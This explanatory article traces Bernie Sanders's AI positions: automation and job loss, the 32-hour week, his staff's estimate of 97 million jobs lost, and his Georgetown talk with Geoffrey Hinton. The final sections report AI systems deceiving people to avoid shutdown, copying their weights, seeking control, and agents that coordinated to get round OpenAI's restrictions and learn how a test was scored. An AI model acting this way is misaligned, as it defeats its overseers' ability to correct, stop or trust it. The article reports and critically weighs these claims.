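# Bernie Sanders's warnings about AI: job loss, loss of human control and a halt to data centres, 2023–2025

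## What Sanders said about AI before October 2025

Bernie Sanders is an independent US senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats. He ran for president in 2016 and 2020, arguing that a small number of very rich people take most of what American workers produce. For years he used artificial intelligence (AI) as one example among many in that argument, but by the end of 2025 he was campaigning on it as an issue in its own right. He had warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade and that people might lose control of it, and he had called for a halt to new data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models.

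Sanders did much of this work from the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). He chaired it in 2023 and 2024, when his side held the Senate majority, and decided which hearings it held. When Republicans took the majority in 2025, he became ranking member, the senior member from the minority side. He no longer set the committee's agenda, but he had a staff who could investigate and publish.

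Sanders was talking about displacement years before he said anything about superintelligence, loss of control or existential risk. Displacement is the loss of existing jobs to a technology, not counting any new jobs it may create. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

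### The 2020 presidential campaign

In about 2014, a Reddit user asked Sanders about a guaranteed basic income if automation pushed up unemployment. In an answer preserved by the basic-income advocate Scott Santens, Sanders said that every American was entitled to "at least a minimum standard of living" and that there were different ways to achieve this. He also complained that real incomes had fallen for millions of people despite a huge rise in productivity, and nearly everything he later said about AI built on that complaint.

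Andrew Yang, a former technology entrepreneur, brought the question back in the 2020 race by campaigning on a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every American to cushion the effects of automation. Sanders shared Yang's concern about automation but opposed a basic income. In an August 2019 interview reported by The Hill (2019), he said there was "no question" that automation and AI would have a fundamental effect on working families, but that "people want to work" and want to be productive members of society. He instead proposed a federal jobs guarantee, with the government hiring people for child care, health care, infrastructure and work against climate change. Yang answered that giving people cash would also create local jobs and reward unpaid care at home, and that not everyone wants to work for the government.

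In the same interview, Sanders said it was "not a bad thing" if technology let someone with a boring job work 20 hours a week instead of 40, provided their pay was not cut in half. He was therefore already thinking about a shorter working week in 2019, although the policy he was promoting was the jobs guarantee.

In the televised debate that October, the moderator, Erin Burnett of CNN, told the candidates that about a quarter of US jobs could be lost to automation in the next ten years. The economist Paul Krugman pointed out that the study behind the question had actually found that a quarter of jobs would face "high exposure to automation over the next several decades". Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or change, so a highly exposed job may survive with different tasks. Krugman thought most of the candidates answered badly, with Sanders a "perhaps surprising"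 exception. MarketWatch quoted Sanders's proposal from that evening to put 15 million people to work rebuilding roads, bridges and water systems.

Axios' *Automation is 2020's least understood issue* (2019) described automation as a sleeper issue that most of the other candidates were not addressing by name. When the news site Vox sent all the candidates a questionnaire that winter, Sanders's campaign wrote that AI and robotics were "not going to be used just to throw workers out on the street". As Bove recounted in *Bernie Sanders sides with Bill Gates* (2023), the campaign promised to cut tax breaks for companies that replaced employees with robots, and to make large companies put workers on their boards and give them a say in decisions to automate. Both measures rest on the assumption that automation will go ahead, and they change who decides on it and who pays for it.

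### The robot tax and the autoworkers, 2023

Sanders published *It's OK to Be Angry About Capitalism* in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In the book, he takes it as given that robots will replace workers "in many industries" and calls for tax and regulatory policy to catch up, so that the change does not become an excuse for "race-to-the-bottom profiteering by multinational corporations". One of his proposals is a robot tax, meaning a tax on companies that replace workers with machines or AI, or on the machines themselves. Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, had argued for such a tax in 2017. As Bove summarises his reasoning, automation could save a company so much time and money that it would come out ahead even after paying the tax.

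Sanders put the case more bluntly on television that week. "Millions of workers are going to lose their jobs," he told Margaret Brennan, according to CBS News' *Full transcript* (2023). He asked who was making those decisions, since he did not hear Congress debating them. When Brennan asked whether he agreed with Gates about taxing robots, he said, "That's one way to do it," and raised the wider question of whether workers or "just the billionaire class" would gain. He also said "I'm not anti-technology" and that a shorter workweek would be a good use of higher productivity. Brennan noted that he wanted a new cabinet-level agency for the future of work and asked whether the Labor Department was already supposed to be doing that job. Sanders replied that in theory it was, but that it was not doing enough.

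"Millions" is vague. Sanders's own later statistics imply a US workforce of roughly 158 million, so the prediction would hold whether 2 or 30 per cent of workers lost their jobs. He gave no date and named no study. The forecast is close to unfalsifiable, but Sanders used it mainly to introduce a point about power, and that point does not depend on how many jobs are lost.

In September 2023 the United Auto Workers (UAW), on strike against the three big Detroit carmakers, demanded a 32-hour week with no cut in pay. Sanders backed the union. He told CNN that the country faced "an explosion" of AI and robotics, that this would make the average worker much more productive, and that the nation had to ask who would benefit (Berger, 2023, *The UAW is calling for a four-day workweek*). The union won a contract with substantial raises but did not get the 32-hour week.

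### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, 2024

Six months later Sanders turned the union's demand into a bill, the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. It would amend the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 to cut the standard week from 40 hours to 32. Employers could still have people work longer, but they would have to pay overtime for the extra hours. The Senate HELP Committee's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Enact a 32-Hour Workweek* gives AI as a reason in its first sentence, describing the bill as a step towards workers sharing in the productivity that "artificial intelligence, automation, and new technology" bring. Senator Laphonza Butler joined Sanders on the bill, Representative Mark Takano introduced a companion in the House, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, endorsed it.

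As chair, Sanders also gave the bill a hearing, on 14 March 2024. His opening statement was mostly labour history, with little about AI. According to the official record, the Senate HELP Committee's *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024), he said that the jobs people have today "ain't gonna be there in many cases in 15 years", and that AI and robotics would transform the economy. The Senate had last held a hearing on the bill's subject in 1955, when the UAW's leader, Walter Reuther, said that automation should make a four-day week possible within a few years and that shorter hours could be a "shock absorber" during the change. Sanders argued that the standard week had not changed in the seventy years since, despite rising productivity, because almost all the gains had gone to the top.

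The size of those gains is somewhat uncertain. Sanders said that American workers were over 400 per cent more productive than in the 1940s. Juliet Schor, a Boston College sociologist who testified for the bill, also cited a 400 per cent rise, counting from 1950, but a footnote to her statement puts output per hour, after inflation, at $22 in 1950 and $83 in 2022. That is nearly four times as much, or a rise of about 280 per cent. Sanders's earlier starting point may explain part of the difference in his case. The argument still holds, since output per hour has clearly grown a great deal while the standard week has remained at 40 hours.

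Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, then the committee's ranking member, argued against the bill. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without reducing weekly pay raises hourly pay by a quarter. Cassidy said that some employers could not survive this, and that others would raise prices, send the jobs abroad, or "automate to replace those workers". The last possibility is the most awkward for Sanders, because a bill meant to protect workers from automation would give employers a reason to automate sooner. Cassidy added that federal law already lets any business try a 32-hour week, and that Sanders had not tried it with his own staff.

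The employer loses nothing if output per hour also rises by about a quarter. Schor had evidence that it can, from trials she studied with the non-profit group 4 Day Week Global. Of 202 companies, 91 per cent were still on the shorter schedule after at least a year, and the American and Canadian ones reported 22.5 per cent fewer resignations and an average revenue gain of 30 per cent over the trial. But the companies, most of them white-collar, had chosen to take part. Schor said in her statement that the trials had no common measure of productivity; the companies rated the effect themselves. She was only then adding comparison companies that kept their old hours. The trials are decent evidence that many willing firms can make up for the shorter hours, but much weaker evidence that a legal mandate would work for a business like the one in Cassidy's example, a family restaurant that is short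 of staff and has seen no productivity gain from AI.

Cassidy told the hearing that AI could raise productivity dramatically, that his office had published a white paper on it the year before, and that he would have been glad to hold a bipartisan hearing on AI's economic effects. He objected to spending the hearing on a bill that, he said, would "never pass Congress". Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster*, from June 2025, also judged such a proposal unlikely to get far in Congress.

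Sanders made the same argument in a CNN opinion piece, *It's Time for a 4-day Work Week*. He wrote that AI and robotics "will radically transform our economy" and that the question was whether billionaires or workers would benefit.

### The Joe Rogan interview, June 2025

Sanders gave the fullest statement of his views from this period in a conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He brought up AI himself, saying, "I think artificial intelligence is going to displace millions and millions of workers," and he expected the executives in charge to care little about them. His first remedy, as in the bill, was to give workers a 32-hour week when AI makes them more productive, "instead of throwing you out on the street". He also wanted health care that does not depend on having a job, and protection for the truck, taxi and Uber drivers whom he expected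 automated vehicles to replace soon. He mentioned Norway's oil fund as a model for spending the wealth from a technology on the whole population.

Rogan kept pressing Sanders, saying that a shorter week helps while there is still work to share, but asking what happens when the whole assembly line runs without people. Sanders granted the point and said more than once that he had no "magic answer". In 2019 he had rejected Yang's payments on the grounds that people want to work. He still told Rogan that work gives people purpose, but he now also thought that people could replace it with "other emotionally satisfying things", and he listed "a decent income" among the things displaced workers should have as a human right. He did not say whether that income would come from jobs or from payments like Yang's.

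Sanders was not speaking as an expert on AI. When Rogan mentioned Waymo, the driverless taxi service, Sanders asked what it was, then said he had seen the cars. He also worried about pupils who let a chatbot write their essays and companies that sell lonely people an artificial friend.

### What was missing

Sanders did not estimate how many jobs AI would destroy in any of these statements. In the Rogan interview, it was Rogan who spoke of "100 million plus people displaced" and asked how they would find meaning. Sanders said he did not have the answer, and neither adopted nor disputed the figure. His own figure of nearly 100 million came in an October 2025 report by his committee staff.

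He did not ask anyone to slow AI down either. When Rogan said that the genie was already out, Sanders agreed, saying there was "no question about it", and added only that the country could not sit around and do nothing. The robot tax might slow some automation by making it more expensive, but Sanders presented it as a way to share the gains.

The closest Sanders came to addressing loss of human control in this period was co-sponsoring a bill on nuclear weapons in May 2023. Senator Ed Markey's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would bar federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control". MeriTalk reported that the bill aimed to write existing Pentagon policy into law. It concerns people handing a launch decision to a machine, whereas the loss of control that worries some AI researchers involves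 machines that people cannot stop.

The Senate was considering that larger fear at the time. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a series of closed-door meetings with AI experts in the autumn of 2023, which Miller (2023) followed in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. One of the last covered what the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* called "doomsday scenarios". No remark by Sanders about extinction or loss of control is known from 2023 or 2024, though he may have made one that nobody transcribed. The subject does not come up in his long exchange with Rogan about AI and work, but it does in an interview with the technology site Gizmodo later that summer.

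## The claim that AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs

On 6 October 2025, Sanders released *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate HELP Committee. These staff work for Sanders as the ranking member, and the committee does not vote on or endorse their reports. Sanders had asked them how "artificial labor", their term for AI and automation used in place of workers, could affect people's livelihoods. They estimated that it could replace 97 million US jobs within ten years. That is about six in ten of the jobs Americans held at the time, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 164 million people in work in November 2025 (*The Employment Situation*, 2026).

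### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff began with O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department that breaks occupations down into tasks. After leaving out some military and creative jobs, they had 774 occupations with 15,638 detailed tasks, 11,905 of them core to the job and 3,733 supplemental. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate each task on a four-step scale: not automatable, automatable with a human in the loop, partially automatable, or fully automatable within ten years. The question covered automation by robots and other machines as well as by language models.

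The rest was arithmetic. Counting each core task twice, the staff combined the ratings into one automation score per occupation. They turned the score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023, and added up the results. Take an invented occupation with a million workers, and let the ratings run from 0 to 1. If its 10 core tasks average 0.6 and its 5 supplemental tasks average 0.3, the score is

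(2 × 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3) ÷ (2 × 10 + 5) = 13.5 ÷ 25 = 0.54

and if the score passes straight through as the share of workers displaced, 540,000 jobs go.

Readers can't tell whether it does pass straight through, because the staff published neither the value they gave each rating nor the formula that converts a score into jobs. Both strongly affect the total. An occupation in which every task was rated "partially automated" would lose half its workers if that rating counts as 0.5, but a quarter if it counts as 0.25. It is therefore unclear how much of the 97 million comes from work that GPT-4.1 rated as fully automatable and how much from work that would still need a person.

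The staff listed the 20 occupations with the largest losses. These are some of them:

| Occupation | Jobs replaced in ten years (millions) | Share of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.31 | 89% |
| Customer service staff | 2.46 | 83% |
| Shop sales staff | 2.37 | 62% |
| Registered nurses | 1.31 | 40% |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | 1.03 | 47% |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.99 | 64% |
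| Personal care aides | 0.97 | 25% |
| Software developers | 0.92 | 54% |

The 20 listed occupations account for about 32 million jobs, a third of the total. FOX 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* wrongly reported that the staff examined only 20 "workforce sectors", while The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* correctly described the 20 as the most affected. Nearly half of the 32 million jobs are in mainly physical occupations such as stocking shelves, cleaning, driving and caring for people at home. Replacing those workers within the decade would require capable, cheap robots, not just better chatbots.

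### The case in Sanders's terms

Fox News published an article by Sanders, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, on the day of the report's release. He gave the percentages for nurses, truck drivers, accountants and others without mentioning that they came from ChatGPT, and he feared that the total "may be an underestimate". His office's press release of the same day, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, mentioned ChatGPT and gave the figure as "up to 97 million", presenting as a maximum the total that his article said might be too low.

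In the article, Sanders cited predictions by people who build or buy the technology. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had predicted in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, expected AI to eliminate "literally half of all white-collar jobs" in the US within a decade. Elon Musk thought that "probably none of us will have a job", except as a hobby. Sanders asked what would happen to tens of millions of people if these predictions were only half right.

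These executives know what AI systems can do, or employ people the systems might replace, so their views deserve some weight. But Amodei and Musk sell AI, and investors will pay more for a product that can do half of all office work. Sanders and his staff cite no calculation behind any of the forecasts. Amodei and Farley were talking only about white-collar work, so their forecasts don't support the claimed losses in restaurants and warehouses.

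The staff also read company filings and investor calls, which give firmer evidence because they concern plans for actual workforces. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expected to have about 10 per cent fewer operations staff in about five years, while the business grew by more than 25 per cent. In one quarter, United Parcel Service handled as many parcels as a year earlier with three million fewer hours of work. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, advertises driver costs 24 to 40 per cent lower and "no workers compensation". These companies clearly mean to use less labour, but the cut JPMorgan expects in one department over five years is much smaller than a loss of six jobs in ten in a decade.

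Some of the evidence also looks stronger in the staff's summary than in their own tables. The staff write in the summary that the insurer UnitedHealth "brags" that AI will direct over half of its calls, but the full sentence continues "to the best resource", so it is about routing calls. Amazon's chief executive did expect a smaller corporate workforce, but the summary omits that in the same message he also expected "more people doing other types of jobs". The staff pair such statements with layoffs, including 27,000 at Amazon since 2022, without showing that AI caused the layoffs.

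The forecast builds on Sanders's older complaint that workers have not shared fairly in economic gains. By the staff's figures, productivity has risen 150 per cent since 1973 and corporate profits more than 370 per cent, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. The pay figure is based on the weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory workers, so it excludes managers and falls when people work fewer hours, even if their hourly pay stays the same. Another measure would give a different gap.

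The staff had better support from the research of two economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. The two traced 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the falling relative wages of people who did routine work in fast-automating industries. They also found that from 1987 to 2016 automation displaced workers faster than new kinds of work appeared. This evidence concerns older machines, but it counts against the assumption that new jobs always make up for lost ones.

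### From tasks to jobs

Critics first objected to the use of ChatGPT. In *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, Mark Sullivan of Fast Company (2025) thought it unlikely that ChatGPT had a reliable view of AI's effects on work today, "much less in the next decade". The economics writer James Pethokoukis (2025) made the same complaint in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, then uploaded the staff report to ChatGPT and asked whether the report's method was sound. He called the answer harsh, but if ChatGPT can't be trusted to predict job losses, its assessment of research methods is weak evidence too.

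The staff built on the method in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, rated O*NET tasks for exposure. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. The staff summarised the result as showing that 46 per cent of jobs could have more than half of their tasks affected by future language models. Eloundou and colleagues measured which work AI might affect. The staff asked about every kind of automation, and then used the affected tasks to estimate how many workers could be replaced, a step the paper did not take.

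That step is where the estimate is weakest. Go back to the invented occupation with a score of 0.54, and assume that the score measures the share of working time that machines take over. Each worker now needs only 46 per cent of the old time for the same output. The share of jobs that survives is 0.46 multiplied by the growth in demand for what the occupation produces:

- If demand stays the same, 46 per cent of the jobs survive.
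- If cheaper output raises demand by half, 69 per cent survive.
- If demand rises about 2.2 times, nobody loses a job.

Multiplying a task score by existing employment doesn't account for that growth. It also assumes that employers automate whatever they can. Sullivan added that a task taking up a tenth of someone's time may be hard to automate, and that this may save the whole job.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, objected that the staff said little about what it costs firms to adopt new technology or how work moves between people and machines. In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, Rinehart (2025) noted that a small change of method had once cut estimates of job loss from 47 per cent to 9 per cent. Estimates for generative AI also vary widely. The staff quote the consultancy McKinsey's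 estimate that AI could automate activities taking up 60 to 70 per cent of employees' time, whereas Pethokoukis cites the bank Goldman Sachs's estimate of about a quarter of tasks in rich economies. Both figures estimate how much work could be automated, not how many people would lose their jobs. The staff blur this distinction again when they write that Goldman predicted the "loss" of 300 million jobs worldwide. The bank had written that AI could expose the equivalent of that many jobs to automation.

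Rinehart's comparison with ordinary turnover is less convincing. He estimates that the US economy sees 480 to 720 million job separations in a decade, which makes 100 million look modest. But most people who leave a job are replaced, whereas the staff were forecasting jobs that disappear. Pethokoukis's figure is more relevant. He says nearly 2 million jobs are eliminated each month, usually with more created. Losing another 97 million over ten years would raise that rate of elimination by about two fifths, and the effect on total employment would depend on whether job creation kept up.

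Critics mostly expect the economy to absorb displaced workers. In *Senator Sanders' Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs*, written for the Lexington Institute, a pro-market think tank, Steidler pointed out that the economy had absorbed hundreds of thousands of telephone operators whose jobs disappeared. Ryan Young, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans 'robot tax' legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025) that demand is infinite, so there will always be more work to do. Sanders's staff responded, without giving a figure, that artificial labor could take the new jobs too, so a factory worker who learns to code could find machines already doing that work. Even if demand is endless, employers may not want people to meet it. Past experience favours the critics, but it would stop being a good guide if machines could do nearly every job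 a displaced worker might move into, as Sanders fears.

The staff were more cautious in the report than in its title. They wrote that "the reality is no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the estimate "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Sanders was less careful with it afterwards. In December 2025, he repeated the 100 million figure and the percentages for five occupations in a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He presented them as findings of his investigation, again without mentioning ChatGPT. By 2026, he was asking about "tens of millions of workers" in a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, which is a vaguer figure and easier to defend.

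### The remedies and their reception

Most of the staff's proposals would change who gains from automation without stopping it. They wanted a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, a robot tax, and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock over ten years and let them elect at least 45 per cent of the board. Workers laid off because of AI would receive severance in shares. A reformed layoff-notice law would require companies to report when automation caused layoffs, which would also supply some of the data missing from this debate. The staff also proposed many other labour policies, including easier union organising, guaranteed pensions, paid leave and a ban on stock buybacks.

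Steidler accused Sanders of using fear of AI to advance a socialist agenda. Sanders had wanted the shorter week and the robot tax before his staff consulted ChatGPT. The 97 million figure is therefore less important to his programme than the headlines suggested, because profit-sharing and board seats depend on other arguments. Fore (2025), in *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone*, noted that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, like Sanders, expect AI to shorten the working week, though Sanders did not say who should pay for it.

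The robot tax drew the harshest criticism. Rinehart asked what would count as a robot, given that some factory controllers come in manual and automated versions, and argued that taxes on profits, capital gains and equipment already apply to automation. The staff never defined the term or set a rate. They made a stronger case that the existing tax code favours machines over workers by letting companies write off equipment quickly. Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, sees much the same imbalance. In *AI and the American Workforce*, she told a HELP subcommittee that firms can deduct the full cost of equipment at once, while the tax break for training stops at $5,250 per employee (Palagashvili, 2026). She proposes more generous tax treatment of training, whereas Sanders would tax machines more heavily.

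Sanders told the Washington Examiner that he would introduce a robot-tax bill, but "not tomorrow". Republican senator Josh Hawley was open to discussing it, but fellow Republican Lindsey Graham expected it to be "dead on arrival". According to Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, the wider Republican reply was that heavy regulation could give China the advantage.

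### The forecast against the figures for 2026

Spread evenly over ten years, 97 million lost jobs would be 9.7 million a year. Losses of that size have not happened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 164 million people in work in November 2026, almost the same number as a year earlier, and unemployment had fallen from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent.

The fall in the unemployment rate is less encouraging than it sounds. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, and that people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. However, few of them seem to have stopped looking for lack of jobs. In November, only 328,000 people told the Bureau that they wanted work but were not looking because they believed there was none for them.

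Total employment can hide displacement if other employers are hiring, so layoffs are a more direct test. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts and the reasons companies give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for January to November at 692,510, 41 per cent lower than a year before. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), reported that companies blamed AI for 142,393 of those cuts, up 160 per cent on the year. That is less than 2 per cent of the number needed over those months if 97 million losses came at an even pace. AI's share is growing, though. Companies attributed 28 per cent of November's cuts to it, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that the companies citing AI now included insurers and makers of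 consumer products.

Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not disclose cuts that AI caused. Surveying workers gives a much higher number. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross who also runs a consultancy in responsible AI, used college funds to have the polling firm YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. Across the whole workforce, 3 per cent would be around 5 million people, compared with the 214,218 cuts that Challenger's firm has linked to AI since 2023. The survey figure rests on fewer than 40 people, who may not know why they were let go. Even 5 million job losses in three and a half years would be well below the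 pace in Sanders's forecast.

Young workers are the most likely exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After they adjusted for firm-wide shocks, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment among experienced workers in the same occupations held steady, and the losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself instead of helping someone do it. The three economists updated the paper in August 2026, and a 2026 Slashdot headline, *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, is consistent with their findings.

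Palagashvili doubts that AI is the main cause. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and young people have also done worse in work with little exposure to AI. Payroll records also miss people who become self-employed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with Brynjolfsson's findings, because a graduate who can't get a first programming job and works in a café instead is missing from his exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, also found fewer permanent hires of young people in exposed occupations, but no difference in total employment between firms that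 use AI heavily and the rest.

One year with little sign of job losses doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2035. Palagashvili cites Federal Reserve staff who think the economy is still building and adopting AI, and that its broad effects on work have yet to appear. AI has also become far more capable since GPT-4.1 rated the 15,638 tasks, so those ratings may prove sounder than the conversion from tasks to jobs. Greater capability doesn't justify that conversion, and so far employers have not behaved as it assumes. In survey results that Palagashvili quotes, more than 95 per cent of firms that use AI reported no change in their total employment, and they used it to assist workers over four times as often as to replace tasks.

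Sanders's complaint about who gains from AI has held up better than his estimate of job losses. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found no effect on employment in the occupations that use AI most, but real wage growth there was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023. It was 10.7 per cent lower for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. Rinehart had faulted the staff for ignoring experiments in which AI helped the weakest performers most, but those experiments measured how well people did their work, not what they were paid.

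## The conversation with Geoffrey Hinton and the warning about losing control of AI

Sanders's first known public remarks about losing control of AI come from the Gizmodo interview in the summer of 2025, probably in July. *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts* mostly covers pay, the 32-hour week and lonely people who befriend chatbots. When the interviewer asked whether he had talked to experts, Sanders said he had just got off the phone with a leading one, whom he would not name. He said "very, very knowledgeable people" worry that humans will not be able to control the technology and that it may control them instead, which he called "kind of the doomsday scenario".

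Sanders was passing on other people's fear of losing control of AI. In the same answer, he described two camps on job losses and said he tended to agree with the one expecting massive losses, but he took no side on control. When he said "This is not science fiction", he was explaining that well-informed people take the idea seriously. He did not say that he believed it himself.

Al-Sibai missed this difference in *Bernie Sanders Issues Warning About How AI Is Really Being Used*, an article for the news site Futurism. The article presented the loss of control as something Sanders believed and likened him to "so many AI doomers before him", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Al-Sibai still approved of Sanders, mainly for wanting to hold technology executives to account over jobs. People who work on existential risk had reason to be pleased that such a prominent politician had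 raised their subject after talking to an expert.

### The evening at Georgetown

On 18 November 2025 Sanders interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in front of students at Georgetown University in Washington. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who helped develop neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Nearly all of today's AI runs on them. Combs recounts in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* that Hinton and his student Alex Krizhevsky made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, after which Google bought Hinton's company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In October 2025 he signed a petition to ban the "reckless development of superintelligence", as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald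 Trump.

Much of the evening was about work. Hinton said that workers who lost their jobs to earlier technologies could usually find others, but that if AI becomes as smart as people, it can do the next job too. Sanders's staff had made much the same argument when they forecast 97 million lost jobs. The argument holds only if AI does become that smart and customers accept a machine where they now want a person.

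Hinton also explained why companies were putting roughly a trillion dollars into data centres and chips. According to The Hoya, a Georgetown student newspaper, he said subscriptions would bring in some of the money, but "these guys are really betting on AI replacing people". Sanders asked whether men like Musk and Bezos worried about mass unemployment. Hinton thought they should but didn't, and that many of them had not absorbed that people without wages cannot buy their products. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) reports that Hinton was also concerned that a government which can fight with robots loses a reason to keep the peace, because its own people no longer die.

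Sanders ended by asking students to raise their hands if AI was a positive force in their lives, and many did. He then asked who was worried about its impact, and almost every hand went up, according to *AI*, a recap by the event's host, the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service. The recap misdates the event to the 19th. The show of hands was not a proper survey, since the students had chosen to attend an event subtitled "The Promise and the Peril" and had just spent the evening listening to Hinton.

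Sanders summed up his view in a line that both student papers quoted, saying the struggle is over "who controls it and who benefits from it", not whether AI is good or bad. He wanted the public to control AI, rather than a few billionaires. Hinton worried that nobody would control it. If Hinton is right, taking AI away from Musk and giving it to the public would spread the gains more fairly but would not reduce the danger of losing control.

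The two men disagreed less about whether AI can be stopped. The Hoya reported that both treated AI as inevitable, and Hinton told the students that universities should not try to keep it out "because that's the future". But he was talking about AI in education, and he had just signed a petition against superintelligence, so he did not think every kind of AI was inevitable.

### Hinton's argument

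Sanders brought up the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer stops taking orders, and asked Hinton whether that was a real concern. The conservative site Hot Air transcribed the answer in *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?*

Hinton began by claiming that AI will become smarter than people, which he said nearly all real experts believe. To show how fast the field has moved, he recalled that 10 or 15 years earlier he and his colleagues would have said that a system able to answer almost any question in ordinary language was 30 to 50 years away. That error is a good reason to distrust experts who say something is far off, but a weaker reason to trust them about what comes next. Hinton himself compared forecasting to driving fast down a freeway while looking in the rear-view mirror.

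He then turned to agents, AI systems that act as well as answer questions. An agent has to be able to set sub-goals, just as someone who wants to get to Europe must first get to an airport. One sub-goal that helps with almost any task is staying in existence, since an agent that has been switched off cannot finish anything. An agent could adopt this sub-goal without being conscious or hating anyone.

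Hinton said that AI systems had already tried to deceive people who meant to turn them off, and had tried to copy their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, to other computers. He named no experiments. It matters whether the systems did this in ordinary use or in tests built to tempt them, because such tests show what a system can do under pressure, not how often it will. Developers can also train an agent to accept being shut down. The behaviour Hinton described would mean that this training is not yet reliable, which is worrying, but it would not mean that reliable training is impossible.

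Gaining more control is another sub-goal that helps with almost anything. Hinton compared agents to politicians, who start out wanting to do good, find that they need more control to do it, and end up concentrating on control. The comparison works best for an agent with a huge, open-ended goal, since more control adds little to a small task such as booking a flight.

Hinton told Sanders that "you can't" just switch off an AI that is escaping human control. By then it would be much more persuasive than any person, and it would convince whoever was about to switch it off that doing so would be a terrible mistake. To show what persuasion alone can do, he pointed out that someone who wants a crowd to invade the Capitol only has to talk to people.

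This last step is the easiest to dispute. A company could require several people to agree before anyone overrides a shutdown, or install a switch that works without anyone talking to the AI. But these precautions would not help much against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, or one that hospitals and banks could no longer do without. Hinton's conclusion is therefore more plausible if people wait until AI is widely used before trying to restrain it.

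An incident in July 2026 gave the argument some support. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking. So the agents adopted sub-goals that nobody had given them, much as Hinton had predicted. Evidence that they were trying to survive is harder to find. One of the messages that Sanders's office quotes ends "Sacrifice rational", which reads more like an agent prepared to give itself up.

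### From a question to a cautious opinion

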